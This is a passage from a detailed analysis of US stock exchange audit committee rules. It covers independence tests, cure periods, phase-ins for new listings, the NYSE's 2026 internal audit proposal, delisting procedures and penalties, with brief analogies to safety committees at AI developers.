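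The NYSE also uses the charter to specify much of what the committee does. The committee must meet to review the annual and quarterly financial statements with management and the auditor. The meeting can be by telephone, but polling members individually is not enough. The committee must also meet separately with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditor, because each may say things in private that they would not say in front of the others. It must ask the outside auditor about any difficulties in its work, such as limits on its access to information. Other duties include discussing the company's approach to managing risk and setting a policy on hiring people from the audit firm. If a director sits on more than three public companies' audit committees, the board must find that the workload won't interfere, and the company must publish that finding.

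The largest difference between the two exchanges is that the NYSE requires an internal audit function, which gives management and the committee continuing assessments of the company's controls and risk management. The company can use its own staff or hire an outside firm other than the one that audits its accounts. The SEC asked in 2003 whether audit committees should have to oversee internal auditors, and left the idea out of the federal rule after commenters split on it. The requirement therefore exists only in the NYSE's rules, which the exchange can relax with the SEC's approval.

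In the summer of 2026 the NYSE proposed giving newly listed companies five years instead of one to set up internal audit. Goodwin's *NYSE Seeks to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years* (2026) explains that the exchange cited newly public companies' concerns about competing demands on management and the difficulty of building the function while a company is still growing. Cooley's *NYSE Proposes Extending Internal Audit Transition Period* notes that the change would also narrow a difference with Nasdaq that may matter to companies choosing where to list.

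Internal auditors objected. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Request for Extension of the Comment Period* (2026) asked for more time to respond than the three weeks allowed. Comments closed on 8 September, and according to CFO Brew's *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline*, most of the more than 100 letters criticized or opposed the proposal. Many of the writers have a professional interest in the requirement because it creates work for them, but they also know better than most what a company goes without in those first years, when its controls are often least developed. The proposal is a small example of the race to the bottom that investors warned about in 2003.

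### Controlled companies

As in 2003, both exchanges exempt controlled companies from their other board independence requirements but not from the audit committee rules. Sections 303A.06 and 303A.07 of the NYSE manual apply to them in full. A founder with 60 percent of the votes can fill most of the board with executives and let them set one another's pay, but a controlled company such as SpaceX still needs at least three independent directors for its audit committee once any phase-in ends.

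The founder cannot sit on that committee, because someone who controls the company counts as an affiliate. But the founder's votes decide who sits on the board, and the committee's members come from the board. The SEC first proposed treating an affiliate's "designee" as an affiliate too. Commenters objected that this could disqualify every director of a controlled company, since the controlling shareholder can elect them all. The SEC dropped the word but warned that an affiliate could not get around the rule by appointing an agent who acts on its directions.

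The members of a controlled company's audit committee can therefore be formally independent and still owe their seats to one controlling shareholder. They have power over the auditor and the committee's budget, but a member who uses that power against the controlling shareholder may not be re-elected. In a company with widely held shares, management often strongly influences who joins the board, but it cannot outvote the shareholders.

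### What documents can and cannot show

An exchange can check nearly all of these requirements from documents. The annual report names the committee's members, and a company listed on the NYSE must make the charter available through its website. Companies normally have directors fill in questionnaires about their jobs, fees and family ties, and ownership filings show who holds large blocks of shares. The committee's complaints procedure and its contract with the auditor are also in writing. Some requirements call for judgment, such as whether a member is financially literate. The company's board usually makes that judgment, and the exchange can confirm that the board did so without reviewing whether it was right.

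This lets an exchange enforce the rules at thousands of companies without sending inspectors or employing experts in each company's business. A committee with two members when the rules require three is plainly in breach, so it is harder for the exchange to favour an important customer. Companies also know in advance what they have to do. The same approach would let an enforcer confirm that an AI developer's safety committee exists, has independent members and controls its own budget, even if the enforcer could not evaluate an AI model.

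But documents reveal little about how well a committee works. The independence tests cover money, employment, family and control, but not friendship, so a chief executive's oldest friend can be an independent director if the two have no financial or family connection. Credentials don't guarantee good oversight either. Robert Jaedicke, a retired accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school, chaired Enron's audit committee.

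An exchange also cannot easily tell whether a committee uses its powers. Minutes may record that the committee met the auditor in private, but not whether anyone asked a difficult question. A charter that lets the committee hire its own lawyers does not show whether members would ever use that power against the chief executive. An exchange can confirm that a company has a complaints hotline, but the rule does not require the company to report how many employees used it or what the committee did in response.

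## From breach to cure: notice, cure periods and phase-ins

An audit committee that meets every requirement can later break one if a member resigns, dies or starts earning a consulting fee from the company. Before the exchange can end the listing, it has to learn of the breach and give the company time to correct it, called a cure period. Newly listed companies get a separate phase-in period to reach full compliance for the first time.

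### How the exchange finds out

Congress banned the listing of companies in breach but did not say how exchanges should detect a breach. The SEC pointed this out in 2003 and relied mainly on the exchanges' existing duty to enforce their own rules. The one requirement the SEC added, which most commenters supported, is that each exchange must make its listed companies notify the exchange promptly after an executive officer becomes aware of any material noncompliance with Rule 10A-3.

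The company has no duty to notify the exchange until an executive officer becomes aware of the problem. Executive officers are the president, the heads of the main business units and others who make company policy. Suppose a subsidiary hires an audit committee member's husband as a consultant for a small fee. The fee disqualifies her immediately, but if nobody at head office connects the consultant with her, the executive officers may not find out until she fills in her next yearly questionnaire.

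Both main exchanges now make companies report more breaches than the SEC requires. The NYSE originally required notice only of material breaches, but the SEC approved a stricter rule in its *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change as Modified by Amendment No. 1* (2009). Since January 2010, a listed company's chief executive has had to notify the NYSE in writing after any executive officer becomes aware of any non-compliance with the exchange's governance standards. Nasdaq's Rule 5625 also covers "any noncompliance", and Nasdaq (2024) confirmed in a filing with the SEC that the rule applies to newly listed companies. Dropping the word "material" was an improvement, because a company in breach would otherwise be the first to judge whether the breach was material, and it has an obvious reason to decide that it wasn't.

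Each year the NYSE also requires a listed company's chief executive to certify that he or she knows of no violation of the exchange's governance standards, or to qualify the certification if there is one. The company must also submit a yearly written affirmation about its compliance. Until 2010 it had to submit an interim affirmation whenever the membership of the board or a key committee changed. It now submits one when the NYSE's form requires it, so the exchange can change the triggers by revising the form.

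The SEC considered making every exchange collect periodic confirmations of this kind. Several commenters supported this, while others thought confirmations redundant if companies already had to report actual breaches. Two exchanges said they required confirmations or planned to. The SEC left the choice to the exchanges, although it accepted that confirmations can be part of an effective monitoring system.

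The argument that a yearly certification is redundant is weak. A duty that begins when an executive learns of a breach gives the company no reason to look for one. The certification requires someone to check by a set date and the chief executive to sign the result. It would probably have uncovered the husband's consulting fee, if only because the company would have sent out questionnaires to prepare it.

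Investors usually learn of a breach through Form 8-K, on which American companies report significant events between their quarterly and annual reports. A company must file one within four business days after its exchange notifies it of a breach of a listing standard, or after it notifies the exchange of a material breach. It must also report a director's resignation. An exchange can therefore discover an unreported vacancy by comparing the resignation with the published list of committee members, but it has no comparable way to discover an undisclosed fee.

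### The right to correct a breach

Section 301 gives a company the right to correct any defect in its audit committee before it loses its listing. The SEC concluded that the exchanges' existing delisting procedures would generally satisfy this requirement.

The statute doesn't specify how long a company must have to cure a breach. The SEC asked whether it should set a maximum, and some commenters proposed 30 or 90 days. Others wanted each exchange to decide because markets differ. The SEC set no general limit, but said it expected every exchange to have "definite procedures and time periods". Although the SEC set detailed rules on who may sit on an audit committee, it let the exchanges decide, in most cases, how long a company may go without a compliant one.

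The right to cure covers all five federal standards, and the rule makes no exception for deliberate breaches. The length of the cure period matters little for most of the standards. A company with no procedure for handling complaints can adopt one at its next board meeting, and a company that has refused to pay the committee's lawyers can pay them. Fixing a problem with the committee's membership takes longer because the company has to find a suitable person willing to serve. The specific time limits in the SEC's and Nasdaq's rules therefore concern membership.

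### When a member stops being independent

The SEC did set a limit for one situation, after commenters worried about members who lose their independence through no fault of their own. In the SEC's example, an audit committee member is a partner in a law firm that does no work for the listed company. The company then buys one of the firm's clients. The firm now works for a subsidiary of the listed company, so the member fails the fee test.

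Paragraph (a)(3) of the rule (eCFR) permits an exchange to let such a member stay on the committee until the next annual shareholders' meeting or one year after the event, whichever comes first. The company must notify the exchange and can use the time to move the subsidiary's legal work to another firm or to replace the member. Nasdaq has adopted this allowance and requires notice immediately after the company learns of the problem.

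The allowance applies only if the cause was outside the member's reasonable control, whether or not the company could have prevented it. In the SEC's example, the company chose to make the acquisition and could have checked for conflicts first. A member who accepts a consulting job from the company gets no extra time, because she could have turned it down. The husband's fee is a harder case, because it depends on whether the member knew about the work and could reasonably have stopped him from taking it.

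A company that uses this allowance must make the same disclosure and self-assessment that the rule requires for most exemptions, both in its annual report and in the proxy statement for the meeting at which shareholders elect directors. The allowance ends no later than that meeting, so unless the company has already filed a Form 8-K, shareholders may find out that a member is not independent only a few weeks before she has to leave the committee.

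### When a seat is empty

If one of three independent audit committee members resigns, the remaining two still satisfy Rule 10A-3, which sets no committee size. The vacancy breaches only the exchange's own three-member rule, so the exchange can set the deadline for filling the seat.

Nasdaq at first gave companies until the next annual meeting or one year, whichever came first, to fill an audit committee vacancy or to cure a member's loss of independence. A company that lost a director just after its annual meeting had nearly a year to find another, while one that lost a director just before the meeting might have a few weeks. Nasdaq proposed a minimum of 180 days. The SEC approved the change in its *Order Granting Approval to Proposed Rule Change To Modify the Cure Period* (2006), saying it would help to correct an anomaly. Both comment letters, from a community bankers' association and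 a society of corporate secretaries, supported the change.

The 180 days do not apply to a member who has lost independence. The SEC noted in 2006 that Rule 10A-3 limits how long such a person can stay, and an exchange cannot extend a federal limit. The two deadlines can therefore be months apart. The table shows both for a Nasdaq company that holds its annual meeting every 20 May.

| Date of the event | Deadline if a member lost independence | Deadline if a seat became empty |
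|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | 20 May 2027 | 20 May 2027 |
| 1 December 2026 | 20 May 2027 | 30 May 2027 |
| 1 April 2027 | 20 May 2027 | 28 September 2027 |

Before the 2006 change, the company in the last row would have had 49 days to fill the seat.

Brüush Oral Care, a Nasdaq-listed maker of electric toothbrushes, got the longest cure period the rule allows. A director resigned on 12 April 2023, and the period ended on 12 April 2024. If Brüush had held its annual meeting within 180 days of the resignation, the period would have ended on 9 October 2023. A meeting between that date and the following April would have ended it on the day of the meeting. A company that holds its annual meeting late can therefore get more time, although exchanges separately require annual meetings.

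Under the rule text that Nasdaq (2024) filed with the SEC, the automatic period covers only a breach caused by a single vacancy. A company cannot use it while also relying on the allowance for another member who has lost independence. If all the committee's members resign, the whole board becomes the audit committee, so a company whose chief executive sits on the board would also breach the federal minimum.

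The text does not clearly prevent a company from using the two periods consecutively. In the last row of the table, the conflicted member would have to leave by 20 May 2027. Her departure would create a vacancy, and the company could argue that it then had until the 2028 annual meeting to fill the seat. The company might therefore go more than a year without three independent members, although the remaining two would both be independent for most of that time.

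The cure period for vacancies also appears to apply if the departing member was the only one with the financial background that Nasdaq requires. The other members must be able to read financial statements, but for up to a year the committee might have nobody who has worked in accounting or finance. The lack of that experience could matter more than the reduction from three members to two.

The NYSE manual's audit committee sections are less specific than Nasdaq's. Their commentary includes Rule 10A-3's opportunity to cure, which covers a member who loses independence for reasons outside his or her control, but unlike Nasdaq's rules, they set no fixed period for filling an empty seat. The NYSE can therefore press a company that could act quickly and give more time to one that is searching in good faith. However, outsiders have a harder time telling whether the exchange treats similar companies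 alike.

### Whether a year is too long

In a year, a company normally publishes three quarterly reports and one set of audited annual accounts, all of which its audit committee reviews. The committee may also decide whether to keep the auditor. Under the federal allowance, a member whose law firm has begun earning fees from the company could take part in all of this work. The commenters who proposed a limit of 30 or 90 days would have restricted such a member to about one quarter's accounts.

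Companies can reply that finding a director takes time. The candidate has to pass the federal and exchange independence tests, understand financial statements and have enough time for the work. The company will want to check the candidate's background, and the candidate will want to look into the company, particularly if the last member left after a dispute. A very short deadline could also lead the board to appoint someone the chief executive already knows, who might pass the formal tests but be less likely to challenge management than a stranger found after a six-month search.

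This reply is stronger for an empty seat than for a conflicted member. When a seat is empty, the remaining members are independent and keep all of the committee's powers, so the main drawbacks are a heavier workload and perhaps a loss of expertise. But a conflicted member continues to vote. The company could remove her from the committee immediately and leave the seat empty while it looked for a successor, and Nasdaq's vacancy rule would give it at least 180 days. Most listed companies also have other independent directors, one of whom may be able to join the audit committee within weeks.

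The annual meeting is also a weak reason for waiting, since most American boards can fill a vacancy themselves between meetings. The SEC could have limited a conflicted member's stay to 90 days without forcing companies to call special meetings. A year to fill a vacancy is easier to defend, particularly for small companies that few experienced directors want to join.

The balance would be different for a safety committee at an AI developer. A developer may release several models in a year, and it cannot reliably take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) after publishing them. A company can correct and reissue faulty accounts, though some investors will already have lost money. A cure period for safety committees could therefore let the developer keep its listing while it looks for a new member, but bar a conflicted member from voting on releases in the meantime.

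### Phase-ins for newly listed companies

Before a company sells shares to the public, its board often consists mainly of executives and venture capital investors. The SEC thought this made it hard to have a fully independent audit committee on the first day of trading. Good candidates might be reluctant to join before they knew whether the offering would go ahead. The SEC also thought some new public companies would benefit from keeping a few committee members who knew the companies' history.

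The SEC first proposed letting one member of a newly listed company's audit committee lack independence for 90 days. Most commenters on this point thought that too strict. The final rule requires only one independent member at listing, a majority within 90 days and full independence within a year.

The federal periods run from the date the company's registration statement takes effect. A company files this document with the SEC before selling shares to the public, and it usually takes effect just before trading starts. The NYSE's other governance phase-ins generally run from the listing date, according to Mondaq's (2004) account of the exchange's guidance. The two dates are normally about a day apart, but a company that counts from the wrong one can miss its deadline.

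If a registration statement takes effect on 1 September 2026 and trading begins the next day, the company needs one independent audit committee member when trading begins, an independent majority by 30 November 2026 and a fully independent committee by 1 September 2027. Anthropic, which joined Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, would have until about mid-February 2027 for a majority and about mid-November 2027 for full independence, if it uses the phase-in. Many companies prefer to comply in full from the first day.

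Only the independence requirement has a phase-in. The committee must have its funding, its complaints procedures and its powers over the auditor from the start. But for the first 90 days the committee could consist of two executives and one independent director, and the executives could outvote the independent director on whether to keep the auditor.

The exchanges' three-member rule used to make it more likely that insiders would outnumber independent directors on a new company's audit committee. Nasdaq observed in its 2024 filing that a company with only one independent director might add non-independent members to reach three. The NYSE addressed the problem in 2009 by phasing in committee size as well as independence, and Nasdaq followed in 2024. A newly listed company now needs one member at listing, two within 90 days and three within a year. If it starts with a single member, that person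 must be independent, so insiders cannot outvote her, though she has a great deal of work to do. On Nasdaq, she must also have the required financial background.

How much time a company gets to comply depends on how it joins the exchange. The table gives Nasdaq's rules since 2024. In a spin-off, a company distributes shares in one of its businesses to its own shareholders, and in a carve-out it sells some of those shares to the public.

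| Type of company | Independence of members | Three-member minimum |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | One at listing, a majority within 90 days, all within a year | One at listing, two within 90 days, three within a year |
| Spin-off or carve-out | Same as for an IPO, if the company qualifies under Rule 10A-3 | Same as for an IPO |
| Shares already registered with the SEC but not listed | All members from listing | Same as for an IPO |
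| Emerging from bankruptcy | All members from listing | From listing |
| Loses its status as a foreign company under SEC rules | Federal tests at all times; Nasdaq's own definition within six months | Within six months |

The federal phase-in is open only to companies that did not have to file public financial reports before their registration. A company that already files them, for instance because its shares trade over the counter, is excluded because it has had time to prepare for public scrutiny. Mutual funds and other investment companies are also excluded.

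The SEC's reasons justify a short delay better than a full-year one. Uncertainty about the offering ends when the offering closes, so it does not explain why a company needs another twelve months. An insider who knows the company's history can attend committee meetings and answer questions without being a member. The best argument for the longer period is that a company may need to find several independent directors at once, since the exchanges also expect most of its board to be independent within a year. Requiring a majority of the audit committee to be independent after 90 days limits the harm from the delay.

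### When a phase-in runs out

A phase-in and a cure period could together give a company almost two years to fill its audit committee. The company might use its full year after listing, still have an empty seat, and then claim another year to fill it. Nasdaq's rules did not address this directly until 2024, although Nasdaq says its staff already refused such claims.

In its *Order Granting Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (2024), the SEC approved a written ban on cure periods for companies that reach the end of their phase-in without ever having complied. Nasdaq will instead send such a company a delisting determination, which starts the process of removing its shares. Nasdaq wanted to limit the total time a company could stay listed without the required independent directors. The SEC agreed that it was reasonable to refuse more time to a company that had failed to comply throughout its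 phase-in. Nasdaq modelled most of its 2024 changes on the NYSE's rules, but not this ban.

The rule treats a company more leniently if it complied during the phase-in and then fell short again. Suppose a company's phase-in ends on 1 September 2027. It appoints its third independent member in March 2027, but one of the three resigns on 1 June. Nasdaq does not treat the company as deficient until 1 September, and the company can then use a cure period. That period runs from the date of the resignation, so it ends no later than 1 June 2028.

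This is fair to a company that found the directors it needed and then lost one, but the rule doesn't say how long the company must have complied. A company could appoint a third member a few weeks before the deadline and lose that person soon afterwards. It would qualify for up to another year, while a company still interviewing candidates at the deadline would face delisting. Nasdaq could reduce the risk by requiring a minimum period of compliance, such as 90 days.

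The proposal drew no comment letters, so the SEC approved these details without scrutiny from investors or companies, though this is unsurprising for a technical change that confirmed existing practice.

### Five years for internal audit

The NYSE's 2026 proposal to lengthen the phase-in for internal audit drew far more attention. In 2013, the exchange first gave newly public companies a year to set up the function. The SEC approved this in its *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change Amending 303A.00* (2013). The NYSE now wants to give them five years, citing the pressures on new companies and arguing that a new group of directors needs time to study the business before it can help design a useful internal audit function.

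The NYSE also argues that other rules would protect investors in the meantime. As *IPOs* (Dunshee, 2026) summarises the argument, the company would still have an audit committee and an outside auditor, its chief executive and finance chief would still have to certify its reports, and Sarbanes-Oxley would still require assessments of its internal controls. The NYSE adds that its internal audit requirement predates Sarbanes-Oxley and can now be seen as a supplement to it. That chronology is doubtful, because the SEC approved the requirement in November 2003, more than a year after the Act became law.

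The larger weakness in this argument is that some of the protections are missing in a company's first years. Sarbanes-Oxley requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting, but a newly public company can leave this assessment out of its first annual report. The Act also requires the outside auditor to give its own opinion on the controls, known as an attestation. Many newly public companies with revenue below about $1.2 billion are exempt from the attestation requirement for up to five years, the same period the NYSE wants to allow for internal audit.

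Many opponents made this point in a form letter to the SEC, which the SEC published as *Letter Type A* (2026). They exaggerated in warning that investors could go five years with "absolutely no independent oversight" of a company's internal controls, because the audit committee must oversee financial reporting, and an outside auditor who finds a serious weakness in the controls during an audit must report it to the committee. But an ordinary audit does not include an opinion on the controls, and a committee that meets several times a year cannot test them itself.

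A separate SEC proposal from May 2026 could greatly widen the gap. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC that the proposal would by default exempt from attestation about 81 percent of the domestic companies the SEC had analysed. He supports simpler categories for public companies but opposes the proposal in its current form, partly because it would turn a temporary concession for new companies into a permanent one for most companies. If the SEC adopted both proposals, a typical new NYSE company could go five years with neither an internal audit function nor an auditor's opinion on its controls.

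The NYSE's competitive argument is stronger, because even a five-year phase-in would leave the exchange with a stricter rule than Nasdaq's. Cooley notes that many larger Nasdaq companies have the function anyway, which suggests that companies often see its value without a rule. But the requirement matters most for a company that would otherwise put off the expense, and that company may well wait the full five years.

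A five-year phase-in also means that some companies will never have to comply, because they will merge, go private or lose their listing for other reasons before it ends. A compromise would be to give companies two years, or to let them wait longer only if an auditor gives an opinion on their controls.

*IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* (Cohn, 2026) reported on 9 September that the Institute of Internal Auditors had asked the SEC to reject the change. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 18 August. Under the timetable Goodwin describes, the SEC then had 45 days to act, until 2 October, or up to 90 days, until 16 November, if it extended the period. The SEC can also open formal proceedings, which would give it until April 2027. The outcome was still unclear in early December 2026.

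The NYSE could propose a five-year phase-in for the internal audit requirement because that requirement is its own, but Rule 10A-3 caps the phase-in for audit committee independence at one year, and only the SEC can change that rule.

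## Delisting and the lesser penalties

If a company is still in breach when its cure period ends, the exchange starts to delist its shares. It usually suspends trading first. The listing ends later, after the exchange files a form with the SEC. Shareholders feel most of the effect at suspension, so it matters a good deal whether an appeal keeps the shares trading.

### Nasdaq's procedure

Nasdaq's listing staff make the first decision under the 5800 series of the exchange's rulebook, *Failure to Meet Listing Standards*. When an automatic cure period runs out, they immediately issue a delisting determination, a letter that names the standard the company has failed to meet and the date trading will stop. The company must announce the letter within four business days, or Nasdaq halts trading in its shares.

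Some audit committee breaches have no automatic cure period, such as when two members resign at once or the company puts its finance chief on the committee. In these cases, the company can submit a plan to comply, generally within 45 days, and the staff can give it up to 180 days from their first notice to comply. Even a deliberate breach does not have to lead immediately to a delisting determination.

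A company that receives a determination can ask for a hearing before a panel of at least two people with no ties to Nasdaq. The panel can order delisting, find that the company complies after all, or grant an exception, which gives the company more time. Its decision must be unanimous. If the members disagree, three new people hear the case and decide by majority.

The next level is the Nasdaq Listing and Hearing Review Council, whose members include investor advocates, company representatives, lawyers and academics. According to Nasdaq, the Council reviews every panel decision, whether or not the company appeals. Nasdaq's board can then choose to review a Council decision, but the company has no right to demand this.

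The table gives the timeline for a Nasdaq company that lost one of its three audit committee members on 1 June 2026 and had until its annual meeting on 20 May 2027 to fill the seat. The dates are based on the staff acting the next day and the company using all the time it is allowed.

| Step | Time limit | Does trading continue? | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff determination | Immediately after the cure period | Yes, until the date in the letter | 21 May 2027 |
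| Request for a hearing, with a $20,000 fee | 7 calendar days | Ordinarily yes, until the panel decides | 28 May 2027 |
| Hearing | Within 45 days of the request, where practicable | Yes | 12 July 2027 |
| Panel exception | Up to 180 days from the determination | Yes | Ends by 17 November 2027 |
| Appeal to the Council, with a $15,000 fee | 15 calendar days from the panel's decision | Not if the panel ordered delisting | Depends on the decision |
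| Council exception | Up to 360 days from the determination | Yes, if the Council allows it | Ends by 15 May 2028 |

At most, the company could keep its listing for almost two years after the resignation, but a panel would want a good reason for a seat that had already been empty for a year. The exceptions also weaken Nasdaq's 2024 ban on cure periods for companies that never complied during their phase-in, since such a company can still request a hearing and ask for up to 180 days to comply.

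Nasdaq suspends trading much faster for some financial failures. A hearing request does not keep shares trading if the company has filed for bankruptcy or its shares have fallen below the $0.10 threshold. In 2026 Nasdaq extended this treatment to companies whose listed securities are worth less than $5 million for 30 consecutive business days. These companies get no cure period and face immediate suspension, which Securities Law Blog's *NASDAQ Approves A Hard $5 Million Market Value Floor For Continued Listing* (2026) describes as more significant than the threshold. The SEC approved the change and then stayed its approval pending a petition for review.

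The slower treatment of audit committee problems makes sense because a company can fill an empty committee seat, and its shares trade normally while it looks for someone. By contrast, a company worth $4 million may be unable to raise its value within six months, and its shares may be hard to trade in an orderly way in the meantime.

### The NYSE's procedure

The NYSE handles breaches of the federal audit committee standards under Chapter 8 of its manual, which also covers companies that fail its financial standards. According to a 2025 SEC order, a company has 45 days from the exchange's letter to submit a plan for returning to compliance, or 90 days if it is not American. If it submits no plan, the exchange begins suspension and delisting.

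Section 804 then governs the delisting. According to the Federal Register (2006), the exchange notifies the company in writing, issues a press release and starts issuing daily notices on the shares' status. The company has ten business days to request a review by a committee of the exchange's board. *Down and Out in the Stock Market* (Macey, O'Hara and Pompilio, 2003) explains that a request usually delays the delisting, but that the NYSE may suspend trading during the review. A Nasdaq company with an audit committee problem can therefore be more confident than an NYSE company that its shares will keep trading during its first appeal.

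The NYSE wrote a firmer timetable for the pay recovery rule. The 2023 text allows a company six months to correct a breach, and the exchange may allow six more, but it will not let the shares trade beyond twelve months from its notice. It can also refuse any cure period. The NYSE's rules set no fixed period for filling an empty audit committee seat, but the exchange could set a similar final date for that.

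### The SEC, the courts and Form 25

Once its internal appeals process is over, the exchange announces the delisting and files Form 25 with the SEC. The announcement must come at least ten days before the delisting takes effect, which is ten days after the filing unless the SEC postpones it. The SEC does not have to approve each case. *Delisting in the United States* (Gelter and Thel, 2024) therefore describes involuntary delisting as mainly a matter of exchange rules.

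The company can ask the SEC to review the exchange's decision, normally within 30 days of receiving notice. Under section 19 of the Exchange Act, the SEC considers whether the grounds for the decision exist in fact, whether the exchange followed its own rules, and whether it applied them consistently with the Act. The request does not stop the delisting unless the SEC orders a stay. If the company loses, it has 60 days to petition a federal appeals court.

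Macey and colleagues found that companies rarely go this far. A company that breaches the audit committee requirements would usually do better to appoint a director than to litigate while its shares trade elsewhere. Even then, a company that Nasdaq has delisted after a hearing must meet the initial listing standards to return. These are generally stricter than the continued listing standards, though a large and profitable company should have little trouble meeting them.

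Delisting does not by itself end a company's duty to publish financial reports. To stop reporting, the company must also deregister its shares with the SEC, which it often cannot do while it has many shareholders. But Rule 10A-3 applies only to listed issuers, so a company delisted for lacking an independent audit committee no longer has to have one, and its remaining shareholders keep receiving financial reports that no such committee has to oversee.

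### Public reprimands and the "BC" marker

Both exchanges can publicly reprimand a company instead of delisting it. Section 303A.13 of the NYSE's manual, which appears in a 2016 printing of its *Corporate Governance Standards*, lets the exchange send a public reprimand letter to any company that violates a listing standard. The NYSE explains there that delisting can hurt the same shareholders the standards are meant to protect. Suspension and delisting remain the penalties for repeated or flagrant violations.

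Nasdaq proposed its own letters in 2005 after concluding that delisting could be out of proportion to a minor breach and could harm investors, according to Cydney Posner, a lawyer at the firm Cooley. In choosing between a letter and delisting, Nasdaq considers whether the violation was inadvertent, whether it materially hurt shareholders and whether the company has corrected it. It also considers whether the company reasonably relied on an independent adviser and whether the company has a pattern of violations.

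One of the first letters went to Paula Financial. Two of its independent directors had resigned, leaving the full board without the independent majority that Nasdaq requires, and the company had not told the exchange. Nasdaq chose a reprimand because the company had returned to compliance by the time it acted (the case comes from another note by Posner).

Neither exchange offers a reprimand letter for a breach of the federal minimum standards. Nasdaq's current definition of the letter excludes any standard "required by Rule 10A-3", and the 2005 proposal that the SEC published already contained the exclusion. The NYSE uses slightly softer wording, stating that the letter "is not intended for use" with companies that fail the audit committee standards in section 303A.06.

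The exclusion follows from the statutory ban on listing companies that do not comply. If an exchange could respond with only a critical letter, a company could keep both its listing and its conflicted committee member for as long as it tolerated the embarrassment.

But the exclusion covers only the federal minimum. The exchanges themselves require three members, a written charter and financial expertise, so they can apparently issue a reprimand for breaches of those rules. A Nasdaq company with only two audit committee members, both independent, could receive a reprimand letter, but a company with three members could not if one of them earned a small consulting fee.

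Oddly, Nasdaq cannot penalize a company that has already corrected a breach of a federal standard, yet it can publicly censure one for the lesser failure of neglecting the yearly review of its audit committee charter. Suppose an audit committee member took $5,000 in consulting fees over four months, and the company removed her from the committee as soon as it found out. Nasdaq has no reason to delist the company, because it now complies, and cannot reprimand it, because Rule 10A-3 requires the standard that was breached. The company may still have to disclose what happened, and the SEC can act if the company misled investors.

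Nasdaq could fix this without weakening the federal rule by allowing a reprimand letter only after the company has cured the breach, so that the letter could not replace compliance. At present, delisting is the exchange's only real penalty for a federal breach, and even a careless company avoids it by curing the breach in time.

To deal with repeat offenders, a Nasdaq hearings panel can monitor a company for up to a year after it returns to compliance if another breach seems likely. If the company fails any listing standard in that time, it gets no cure period and Nasdaq staff promptly issue a delisting determination. The panel must impose monitoring after certain financial and reporting failures, but it can choose whether to do so after an audit committee breach.

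While a breach continues, the NYSE also warns investors by adding "BC", for "below compliance", to the company's ticker symbol. Its *Noncompliant Issuers* page lists these companies and gives late filers of financial reports a separate marker, "LF". In 2009, the SEC described the BC marker as the NYSE's mildest response to a company that violates the exchange's governance disclosure rules, followed by a reprimand letter and then delisting.

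Unlike a reprimand, the marker is compatible with the federal rule, because it accompanies a cure period and does not end the exchange's duty to delist. But it gives investors very little information. The exchange uses the same two letters for a company whose market value has collapsed and one with a vacancy on its audit committee, so an investor has to look up the reason.

### What delisting costs

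The best-known estimates come from companies that left the two main markets around the time of the dot-com crash. Macey, O'Hara and Pompilio (2008) studied the 63 companies that the NYSE delisted against their will in 2002. Of these, 57 moved to the Pink Sheets, a service that publishes dealers' prices for unlisted shares and sets no listing standards. They excluded two of these for lack of data or trading and, for the other 55, compared the 60 trading days before the move with the 60 after it.

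*Off but Not Gone* (Harris, Panchapagesan and Werner, 2008) studied a much larger group of 1,098 companies that Nasdaq delisted between 1999 and 2002. Both papers measured the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a share. Trading is more expensive when the spread is wide.

| Measure | 55 NYSE companies | 1,098 Nasdaq companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average quoted spread, as a share of the price | From 5.9 to 16.9 percent | From 12.1 to 33.9 percent |
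| Volatility | More than doubled | Rose from 4.4 to 14.3 percent, then quickly fell to slightly above its old level |
| Trading volume | Fell by more than half for bankrupt companies, with little change for the rest | Fell by two thirds |

The NYSE companies' shares closed at an average of $0.95 on their last day on the exchange and $0.48 on their first day on the Pink Sheets. Without the bankrupt companies, the averages were $1.09 and $0.59. For companies delisted from Nasdaq, Angel, Harris and colleagues (2004), in *From Pink Slips to Pink Sheets*, put the average loss of shareholder wealth at 19 percent. They found larger losses where the violation was more serious and where the shares moved to a less developed market.

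Delisting itself may not have caused all of this harm. These companies were failing, and investors may have taken the announcement as a sign that the exchange saw little hope for them. Macey and colleagues acknowledge this for the fall in price. The evidence that delisting itself raised trading costs is more convincing. Harris and colleagues found that trading conditions worsened mainly on the delisting date, although the process takes at least 90 days and investors would have known it was under way. That timing suggests that losing the exchange's market caused much of the harm.

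A fairer test compares delisted companies only with others that broke the same rules. *The Real Effects of NASDAQ Delistings* (Liu, 2016) does this for companies that violated Nasdaq's continued listing standards between 2000 and 2009, comparing those that lost their listing with those that returned to compliance. The companies that recovered were probably healthier to begin with, and a researcher still has to allow for that.

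None of these studies shows what would happen to a profitable company that lost its listing over its audit committee. In the NYSE sample, the exchange's most common reasons for delisting were a share price below the minimum (40 companies) and too low a market value (39), and 20 of the delistings involved bankruptcy. Size also matters, since the average spread among the nine largest companies rose only from 3.6 to 6.8 percent. Measured in cents per share, their average spread fell, partly because the Pink Sheets allowed prices in fractions of a cent.

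A large, healthy company would therefore probably keep more of its trading than these averages suggest. But it could not do what six of the 63 NYSE companies did and move to a rival exchange, because every exchange must apply the same audit committee rule. Many funds would also have to sell the company's shares.

### Whether the penalty hits the wrong people

Shareholders bear these losses, though the audit committee rule exists to protect them. They did not appoint the conflicted member, and most cannot remove her before the next annual meeting. Executives who own shares lose too, but an executive who wants a weak audit committee may have more to fear from honest accounts than from a lower share price.

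Gelter and Thel, summarising their work for Oxford Law Blogs (2024), call delisting harsh and typically unnecessary because the SEC has other ways to enforce the law. Their argument is good where the SEC can fine the company or its officers for the same conduct. It is weaker for audit committees, because Congress set no other specific penalty and a company that openly admits its breach has made no false statement for the SEC to punish.

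In an earlier version of their paper, Macey and colleagues proposed that an exchange keep trading a struggling company's shares but add a letter to its symbol to show that it no longer qualified for listing. They wanted to reserve delisting for companies that commit fraud or otherwise endanger investors. Harris and colleagues similarly argued that enforcing Nasdaq's minor standards costs more than it is worth.

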